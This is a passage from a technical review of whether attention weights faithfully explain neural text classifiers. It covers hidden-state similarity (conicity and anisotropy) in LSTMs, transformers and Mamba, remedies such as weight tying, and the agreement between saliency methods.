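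This is good evidence that ordinary training leaves the word as a minor part of the hidden state, but weaker evidence that it removes information about the word. The clustering method groups vectors by distance, so it can miss information held in small differences. Tying minimizes the hidden state's distance to the embedding, so it is almost guaranteed to increase this measure. An increase is less automatic with masked-word prediction. Across the wider range of models in Tutek's thesis, tying consistently raised mutual information, but masked-word prediction did not.

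Tutek and Šnajder treat the residual connection's scores as close to the best obtainable, and these scores are higher than tying's on four of the five datasets. Yet the model's response to shuffling was about the same as with concatenation, which mostly changed nothing. Restoring the word's identity is therefore not enough to make attention matter, and the shared summary must also stop determining the label.

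The average per-word probability, used earlier to show how well single states predict the label, tests for such a summary. The values for additive attention were:

| Dataset | Unmodified | Residual | Tying | Masked-word prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.712 | 0.685 | 0.586 | 0.630 |
| AG News | 0.887 | 0.822 | 0.615 | 0.695 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.811 | 0.551 | 0.577 | 0.514 |
| IMDB | 0.625 | 0.609 | 0.533 | 0.562 |
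| Anemia | 0.568 | 0.547 | 0.531 | 0.515 |

Tying brought every average closer to 0.5, as expected if most words are neutral and only a few support the label. Words that strongly favour opposite labels could also average near 0.5, but the individual sentences that Tutek and Šnajder plotted are consistent with most words being neutral. In one SST sentence, the unmodified model's probability at most words was nearly the same as its probability for the whole sentence, while the tied model kept neutral words near the decision boundary. The remedies made little difference when a model was unsure of its prediction, and Tutek and Šnajder suspect that leakage happens only when the model is confident.

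The remedies do not correct a model's mistakes. All the models misclassified a sentence about people who like "difficult films", apparently because of the word "difficult". A faithful heatmap would highlight that word, even though it is a bad reason for the prediction.

Tying also made the heatmaps more plausible. Tutek added up the attention on words from a published list of 6,800 positive and negative terms. Converted to shares of all attention, the results were:

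| Dataset | Unmodified | Concatenation | Tying | Masked-word prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 25% | 34% | 38% | 32% |
| IMDB | 26% | 38% | 46% | 46% |

These averages cover several types and depths of network. Concatenation produced a sizeable gain here, but it hardly changed the LSTM's sensitivity to shuffling on either dataset. This is another reason not to assume that a sensible heatmap is faithful.

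Two other studies support the view that the fault lies in the link between word and hidden state rather than the link between hidden state and output. Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, measured the mutual information between hidden states and the model's output. With a bidirectional LSTM and additive attention, the states with the most attention tended to be the most informative about the output. This is partly expected, since a heavily weighted state contributes more to the output, and the result doesn't show which words those states represent.

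Meister and colleagues changed the attention weights rather than the hidden states, replacing the softmax with functions that set many weights to exactly zero. This gives a cleaner heatmap, but on IMDB, the more weights they forced to zero, the less attention agreed with gradient scores for the input words. Focusing on fewer states does not help identify the important words if each state draws on most of the text.

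### Agreement between saliency methods

If mixing words in the hidden states makes attention unreliable, it might also affect saliency methods, which trace importance back through those states. Jukić and colleagues tested this by comparing the conicity penalty with tying. They trained a bidirectional LSTM with additive attention and DistilBERT, a small transformer, on the datasets SST, IMDB, SUBJ and TREC. In SUBJ, the model must distinguish subjective snippets about movies from objective ones, and in TREC, questions about people from questions about other entities.

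They ran each model with five random seeds and applied four saliency methods: integrated gradients, DeepLIFT (which traces how far each neuron's activation departs from its value for a neutral input), and a variant of each based on Shapley values, which divide credit using a rule from game theory. They averaged the correlation over all six pairs of methods, using both Kendall's τ and Pearson's correlation. For each penalty, they chose the largest weight that kept F1 on validation data within three points of the unmodified model's.

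| Model | Dataset | Pearson, unmodified | Pearson, conicity penalty | Pearson, tying | Weight of conicity penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | SUBJ | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 1 |
| LSTM | SST | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 1 |
| LSTM | TREC | 0.52 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 1 |
| LSTM | IMDB | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.3 |
| DistilBERT | SUBJ | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 5 |
| DistilBERT | SST | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.1 |
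| DistilBERT | TREC | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.53 | 0.1 |
| DistilBERT | IMDB | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 1 |

Jukić and colleagues conclude that the two techniques increase agreement "consistently and significantly" across all models and datasets. That is true of tying, which raised both correlations in all eight comparisons. The conicity penalty raised Pearson's correlation in five and lowered it in three. It also raised Kendall's τ in five, but not the same five. On the LSTM, τ fell from 0.52 to 0.48 on SUBJ, where Pearson's correlation rose, and rose from 0.47 to 0.52 on IMDB, where Pearson's correlation fell.

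The penalty may have failed where its weight, shown in the last column, was too small. Pearson's correlation rose in every case with a weight of 1 or more and fell in every case with a weight of 0.3 or less. At a weight of 0.1, the penalty has little effect on the loss. The contrast on DistilBERT may thus arise because the penalty damages accuracy before it becomes strong enough to help, in which case lower conicity could still be useful. This remains uncertain because the weight varies along with the dataset and the model across the eight comparisons.

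A strong enough penalty could do more than tying. On TREC, it made the four methods almost interchangeable for the LSTM. Kendall's τ also rose, from 0.37 to 0.77, so the agreement extends beyond one or two dominant words.

The averages also depend on which methods Jukić and colleagues compared. In the unmodified LSTM, DeepLIFT and its Shapley variant agreed perfectly on every dataset, and integrated gradients and its variant correlated at 0.78 to 0.94. The low averages therefore come from disagreement between the two families of methods. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that one version of DeepLIFT converges to integrated gradients when input changes are small, so the two families are mathematically related.

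### Agreement and faithfulness

Jukić and colleagues acknowledge that they have no true importance scores to compare with. Treating agreement as a sign of faithfulness assumes that most saliency methods are close to the truth, an assumption they say they cannot verify. They defend agreement as a useful addition to other tests, which have their own weaknesses. For instance, erasing words creates texts unlike anything in the training data.

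They also assume that a trained model has only one correct ranking of the words for each prediction, so that any disagreement means at least one method is wrong. Neely and colleagues had already disputed this, and Sarpong and Commey trace many disagreements to choices within each method, such as which neutral input to compare with. High agreement may then only mean that these choices no longer affect the rankings for that network.

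The results weakly suggest that this happened. Saliency methods agreed least on texts that were easy for the models to classify. On SST, the average correlation was 0.24 for texts classified correctly after every round of training and 0.36 for those classified correctly about half the time. Jukić and colleagues suggest that an easy text contains so much evidence for its label that small changes hardly affect the output, leaving little for gradients to measure. Tying raised agreement on both groups, to 0.57 and 0.63, but it also made DistilBERT less confident. Some of the gain may therefore have come from the output responding more to the inputs, whether or not the hidden states represent their words any better.

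Recent studies that tested saliency scores by intervention give further reason for caution. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared Shapley-based scores for a network's internal features with the measured effects of changing them. Most of the associations disappeared after correction for the number of tests. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, trained a classifier of brain scans with a penalty that encourages consistent heatmaps. The most highlighted point fell inside the tumour in 36% of scans, up from 27%. However, of three tests that removed or restored parts of the image, one improved, one got worse and one did not change. A penalty can therefore improve the property it targets, or a related one, without making explanations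 more faithful.

### Cause or symptom

For Jukić and colleagues, both penalties address one underlying problem, which is that hidden states act as representations of the whole text. High conicity would then be a symptom of lost word identity. The published figures fit this account. Four datasets have both a conicity from Mohankumar and colleagues and a mutual information score from Tutek and Šnajder, each for unmodified models:

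| Dataset | Conicity | Mutual information between word and state |
|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.77 | 1.566 |
| IMDB | 0.69 | 2.455 |
| SST | 0.68 | 2.324 |
| Anemia | 0.46 | 3.711 |

The correlation is −0.99, so the states that are most alike appear to carry the least information about their words. This is suggestive at best, since there are only four datasets and two different sets of models, and vocabulary also affects mutual information.

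Lost word identity alone doesn't explain two other results. Attention mattered less with the residual connection than with tying, and the conicity penalty beat tying on SST and TREC. Both results make sense if the immediate cause of the problem is a shared summary that decides the label. A strong conicity penalty removes much of that summary. Tying removes it and also keeps each state near its word, while the residual connection restores the word but leaves the summary in place.

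On this reading, conicity is an indirect sign of the summary, and lowering it does not ensure that a state represents its own word. Neither Tutek and Šnajder nor Jukić and colleagues report the conicity of their tied models, and Mohankumar and colleagues did not measure how much information the Diversity LSTM's states contain about their words. Measuring both in the same networks would show whether each remedy also fixes the problem the other targets.

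## Similar representations in transformers and state-space models

Mohankumar and colleagues used conicity to compare the hidden states within one text. Most studies of newer models instead measure anisotropy, usually with vectors from many different texts. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) describes anisotropy as high cosine similarity even between vectors with unrelated content.

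### Within a text and across texts

As with LSTMs, a comparison across texts is needed to tell a fixed offset from a direction specific to each text:

| Average cosine within a text | Average cosine across texts | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | Every vector contains the same offset, whatever the text |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | Each text has its own shared direction, such as a running summary |

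In a long text, conicity would be about 0.95 in both cases.

Ethayarajh compared conicity within a sentence to a baseline, the average cosine between random words from different contexts, in GPT-2, BERT and the LSTM-based ELMo. In GPT-2, the baseline was about 0.6 in the middle layers and almost 1 in the last layer. Conicity within a sentence was roughly equal to the baseline in most layers, so Ethayarajh concluded that words in the same GPT-2 sentence are no more alike than random words. In BERT and ELMo, conicity exceeded the baseline by more than 0.20 in all but one layer, and the excess was largest in ELMo.

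These results fit a fixed offset in GPT-2, but they are less informative about the other two models. Ethayarajh's correction is too small, so an excess of 0.2 need not mean that words in a sentence are more alike than random ones. The GPT-2 result is also odd because, for vectors of equal length, a conicity of 0.6 implies an average pairwise cosine of at most 0.36, which would make words in the same sentence less alike than random words. Unequal lengths could explain this, since one very long vector would pull the sentence's mean away from the other words.

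The cause of anisotropy is also unsettled. Bernas and colleagues review evidence for several causes, including rare words, the training objective and self-attention. In the Pythia and SmolLM2 models they measured, the embeddings of frequent words moved less between training checkpoints than those of rare words, with a correlation of about −0.5 between log frequency and movement. The correlation was much weaker in two EuroBERT models, at about −0.2 and 0.1.

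### What a shared offset does to attention

A transformer's attention head computes a query, a key and a value from each token's vector. The attention score from token $s$ to token $t$ is the dot product of the query of $s$ with the key of $t$. The head converts these scores into weights, which it applies to the values.

Suppose every token's vector is $x_t = m + d_t$, where $m$ is an offset common to all tokens. If the matrix $W_K$ produces the keys, the score is

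$$q_s \cdot W_K x_t = q_s \cdot W_K m + q_s \cdot W_K d_t.$$

The first term is the same for every $t$. *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (2024) proves that adding a constant to all the scores leaves the attention weights unchanged, so the offset in the keys has no effect. As in an LSTM, the offset in the values adds the same vector to the output whatever the weights are.

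Two tokens with vectors (141, 1) and (141, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.9999. If an attention head uses these vectors directly as keys and values, a query of (0, 2) gives scores of 2 and −2, and so weights of 98% and 2%. The second number of the output is then 0.96. Swapping the weights changes it to −0.96, which could reverse the prediction if later layers depend on that number.

An experiment on trained models confirms part of this algebra. Many transformers add a learned bias to every key, which acts as a shared offset. *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention* (2023) reports that changing the key biases of RoBERTa-large and two sizes of BART left their output vectors the same to within 0.00001, while changing the query or value biases altered the outputs considerably.

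The sensitivity to query biases shows how an offset can still influence attention. If the queries also contain $m$, the score includes $(W_Q m) \cdot (W_K d_t)$, which differs between tokens. The offset can then make every position attend to the same few tokens, but this does not make the attention weights interchangeable.

The cancellation is less complete in some newer models, which rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. A shared key offset then changes a token's score based on its position, but not on which word it is. Transformers also rescale each vector before attention, so a very large offset shrinks the differences between tokens. Later weights can enlarge these differences again, within the limits of numerical precision.

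### A cosine of 0.9999 in Mamba

State-space models such as Mamba read a text one token at a time and carry a state forward, much as an LSTM carries its memory:

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t u_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t$$

Here $u_t$ is the input at token $t$. The matrix $A_t$ sets how much of the old state remains, $B_t$ writes the new input into the state, and $C_t$ reads an output from it.

Wagh and Singh (2026), in *Lost in State Space*, tested whether Mamba's states could serve as ready-made summaries of sentences. They trained small classifiers on vectors extracted from Mamba-130M, a trained model with 130 million parameters, without changing the model. The raw states after different sentences had an average cosine of 0.9999, an angle of less than one degree, even when one was about cats and another about quantum mechanics. On CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatically acceptable,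 the classifier labelled all 1,043 sentences acceptable, including the 322 that were not.

Wagh and Singh's other results contradict their conclusion that the classifier's input was effectively constant. A classifier on the same kind of raw state reached 79.0% accuracy on sentiment in SST-2, where guessing would get about half right. The cosines between raw states also had a rank correlation of 0.281 with human ratings of sentence similarity, slightly higher than the 0.236 for averaged outputs. The small differences between states therefore contain usable information. The classifier may have failed on CoLA only because it could not learn to use these differences, on a task where even the best Mamba vectors scored 0.253, with 0 being guessing and 1 being perfect. Subtracting the average state and rescaling the remainder before training would test this explanation.

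The published cosines also disagree with one another. STS-B, in the table below, is a set of sentence pairs with human similarity ratings.

| Vector for each sentence | Average cosine, STS-B pairs | Average cosine, ten unrelated sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Raw final state | 0.9992 | 0.9999 |
| Average of the token outputs | 0.9966 | 0.453 |

The two cosines in the second row are hard to reconcile, since 0.9966 is an angle of 5 degrees and 0.453 is an angle of 63 degrees. Some STS-B pairs are close paraphrases, which raises the average, but the average could reach 0.9966 only if fewer than 1% of the pairs were as dissimilar as the ten sentences typically are. Wagh and Singh do not explain the gap. They use the lower figure, from a heatmap, to argue that only the raw state is anisotropic, but the higher figure, from their table of results, suggests that the averaged outputs are too.

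They suggest that this happens because the state decays slowly and every input pushes it in a similar direction, but they did not test this explanation. A small shared component can build up in an LSTM's memory in a similar way.

They also tried to fix the problem without training. At each token, they removed half of the part of the new input that points along the current state. The average cosine stayed at 0.9999, and the correlation with human similarity ratings fell from 0.316 to 0.259. (Both figures are for outputs taken at the end of each 32-token stretch of text.)

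This failure is not evidence against the Orthogonal LSTM, which removes the whole component along the earlier states and is trained with that rule. The Mamba version changes only what the model adds to the state. If the old state has length 10, does not decay, and receives a perpendicular input of length 1, the new state still has a cosine similarity of 0.995 with the old one. The two methods also address different kinds of similarity. A network that gave (1, 0) for the first word of every text and (0, 1) for the second would satisfy the Orthogonal LSTM's rule, even though all two-word texts would end in the same state. Wagh and Singh suggest that their method would need training to work.

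Mamba has no attention layer, so these results do not test attention heatmaps. According to *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026), researchers have interpreted Mamba's recurrence as a form of attention without a softmax. Hoang, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth in State-Space and Transformer Architectures*, give the implied weight of token $j$ at position $t$ in the later Mamba2:

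$$T_{t,j} = \Delta_j\,(c_t \cdot b_j)\prod_{u=j+1}^{t} a_u$$

The factor $\Delta_j$ sets how strongly the model writes token $j$ to its state, $c_t \cdot b_j$ measures how well the read vector at $t$ matches the write vector at $j$, and the product gives the decay since token $j$. These weights can be negative and need not sum to 1. Unlike in softmax attention, an offset shared by all the inputs therefore doesn't cancel when the weights change, so the geometric argument would need a different form for Mamba.

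### Tokens within one input

Hoang and colleagues use a measure closer to conicity because it compares the tokens of a single input. They ran 21 models on 2,000-token texts from seven datasets and measured the effective rank of each layer's token vectors, an estimate of how many directions the vectors spread across. A normalized rank of 1 means the vectors are spread equally across all available directions.

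| | Transformers | State-space and related models | Hybrids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest rank in any layer | 0.476 | 0.493 | 0.495 |
| Rank in the last layer | 0.416 | 0.274 | 0.281 |
| Share of the highest rank retained | 87.3% | 55.2% | 56.1% |
| Rank in the last layer, random weights | 0.233 | 0.705 | 0.689 |

On average, state-space models lose more of their token diversity by the last layer than transformers do, but individual models differ widely. Mamba-1.4B retained 35.4% of its highest rank, while DeltaNet, another recurrent model, retained 93.1%. In the last row, where random weights replace the trained ones, the order of the model families reverses, so recurrence alone does not make token vectors similar, and what the models learn matters more. The LSTM studies lack this kind of comparison.

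*Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models* (2025) also finds that token vectors become similar faster with depth in a 1.4-billion-parameter Mamba than in a transformer of the same size. Its measure divides the squared distances between token vectors by their squared lengths. For vectors of length 1, this equals one minus the average pairwise cosine, so the result is directly relevant to conicity.

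Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) found what at first seems to be the opposite in *Global Divergence, Local Convergence*. They pooled about 500,000 token vectors from many texts and found that Mamba's vectors were spread far more evenly than those of transformers, in which a single direction dominated the variance. In a hybrid model, that direction became more dominant after each attention layer and less dominant over the Mamba layers that followed.

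These two studies' results are compatible. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz found that Mamba models used more dimensions in all but the final layers, where Hoang and colleagues saw diversity fall. Neither study conflicts with Wagh and Singh's figure of 0.9999. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz examined the vectors passed between layers rather than the internal state, and one of their measures, IsoScore, subtracts the mean and so ignores any shared offset.

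Token vectors with low diversity could still hold information about the input. Hoang and colleagues trained classifiers to predict an answer's position in the input, using only the last token's vector. In the last layer, accuracy was 55.1% for Mamba2 and 90.8% for a version with some attention layers, although the two models retained similar shares of their token diversity (10.0% and 11.7%). The researchers also show that a linear classifier with $K$ possible answers uses at most $K - 1$ directions, just as a two-label LSTM uses only the direction $w$.

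### When anisotropy distorts a measurement

High similarity can mislead researchers even when it does the model no harm. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, compared four measures of how far a model represents different languages in the same way:

- **CKA** (centered kernel alignment) tests whether sentences that are close together in one language are also close together in another.
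- **ANC** (average neuron-wise correlation) tests whether individual neurons respond similarly to a sentence and its translation.
- **GMM dominance** keeps only the directions with the most variance, then counts the tokens that fit another language's cluster better than their own.
- **ILO** (interlingual local overlap) measures how often a token's nearest neighbours belong to other languages.

They applied these measures to 21 models with 125 million to 14 billion parameters. They also trained each model on tasks in English and tested it in other languages, which gives the transfer score below.

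| Model | GMM dominance | ILO | Transfer score | Average cosine of random vectors | Directions holding 98% of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.99 | 3,477 |
| XGLM-4.5B | 0.03 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 1,702 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.99 | 2 |

The measures differ most on XGLM. GMM dominance groups it with OPT, which was trained mostly on English text, while ILO groups it with the multilingual BLOOM. The transfer score supports ILO's grouping.

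Holmström and colleagues trace the disagreement to anisotropy. In layers with high GMM dominance, a classifier could not identify a token's language from the directions that the measure keeps, but it was 96% to 99% accurate using the directions that the measure discards. Tokens from different languages therefore looked alike only because the measure omitted the directions that distinguish them. This is strong evidence that GMM dominance is unreliable for these models.

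But "anisotropy" here covers both a high average cosine between vectors, which means they lie in a narrow cone, and variance concentrated in a few directions. OPT and Qwen3 both have an average cosine of 0.99, but it takes 3,477 directions to hold 98% of OPT's variance and only two to hold 98% of Qwen3's. GMM dominance follows the number of directions, not the cosine, so a narrow cone alone doesn't explain the failure. For ILO, subtracting the average vector changed the scores by only 0.003 on average. Holmström and colleagues suggest that the shared direction of the cone inflates CKA, but CKA normally subtracts the mean first. A few high-variance directions are a likelier cause, and Ben-Artzy and Schwartz warn that they can dominate CKA.

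Across the 21 models, the rank correlation with transfer was 0.90 for ILO, 0.84 for ANC, 0.52 for GMM dominance and 0.14 for CKA. Only ILO remained associated with transfer within model families. The two families with the best transfer, Qwen3 and SmolLM3, were also among the most anisotropic. This fits the research that Bernas and colleagues review, which no longer treats anisotropy as simply a defect. All four measures describe representations and none uses attention weights, so their failures are not evidence about attention heatmaps.

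### Conicity in reasoning models

Sharma and colleagues are among the few to measure conicity itself in recent language models, though they used one averaged vector per problem rather than vectors for individual tokens. For four models on mathematics, science and programming problems, they found conicities of 0.87 to 0.99, both for prompts and for the reasoning the models wrote before answering. The prompt and reasoning vectors formed separate cones, whose mean directions had an average cosine of about 0.66.

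Their method, Rotate2Think, finds the rotation that best maps prompt vectors to reasoning vectors on solved problems. For a new problem, it rotates the prompt's vector and inserts the result where the model's reasoning would begin. Accuracy rose in 30 of 32 comparisons, but 16 of the 32 used competition exams with 30 questions each, and in ten of those the gain was a single question.

High conicity also makes the rotation look more accurate than it is. Sharma and colleagues report a cosine above 0.96 between predicted and actual reasoning vectors, but predicting the mean every time would already give an average cosine of about 0.93, which is the conicity by definition. They did not try inserting the mean reasoning vector, so the gains may come from a general signal to start reasoning, with little contribution from the particular problem.

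### The missing test for transformer attention

Searches of work from 2025 and 2026 found no study that directly tests whether similar token vectors make a transformer's attention weights uninformative. Jukić and colleagues had earlier penalized conicity in DistilBERT, but they measured agreement between saliency methods and did not shuffle the attention weights.

Recent papers raise related doubts, mostly about the link between vectors and words rather than the similarity of the vectors. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) notes that attention weights influence a transformer's output only indirectly, and suggests randomizing them as one possible approach. *LLMs Explain't* (2026) questions whether the vector at each position still represents the word that started there. *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token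 Perturbations* (2025) cites Brunner and colleagues' finding that the original token becomes harder to recover in deeper layers.

Attention can also mislead for a reason unrelated to similarity. Attention weights are never negative, so they cannot mark a word as counting against the prediction. In *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) removed the word or image region with the most attention and found that the model became more confident in its prediction for 31% of examples on Yelp, 28% on AG News and 40% on a set of questions about images. Multiplying each weight by its gradient gives a score that can be negative. For the item with the strongest score, positive or negative, the sign disagreed with the effect of removing the item in only 2%, 3% and 6% of examples. When Liu and colleagues ignored the gradient's sign,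 removing that item raised the model's confidence in 15%, 7% and 25% of examples, so the improvement came partly from choosing a better item and partly from the sign. Mismatches also became more common as the models gained layers, but Liu and colleagues did not measure whether the vectors became more alike.

A direct test would have to examine each head's value vectors, because the value matrix can shrink or enlarge the differences between token vectors. For each text, researchers could measure how far a head's values spread around their mean, then shuffle that head's attention weights and record the change in the model's output. They would need to compare texts of similar length for which the model is equally confident and the attention weights are equally concentrated. If similarity makes attention uninformative, the output should change least for the texts whose values are closest together.
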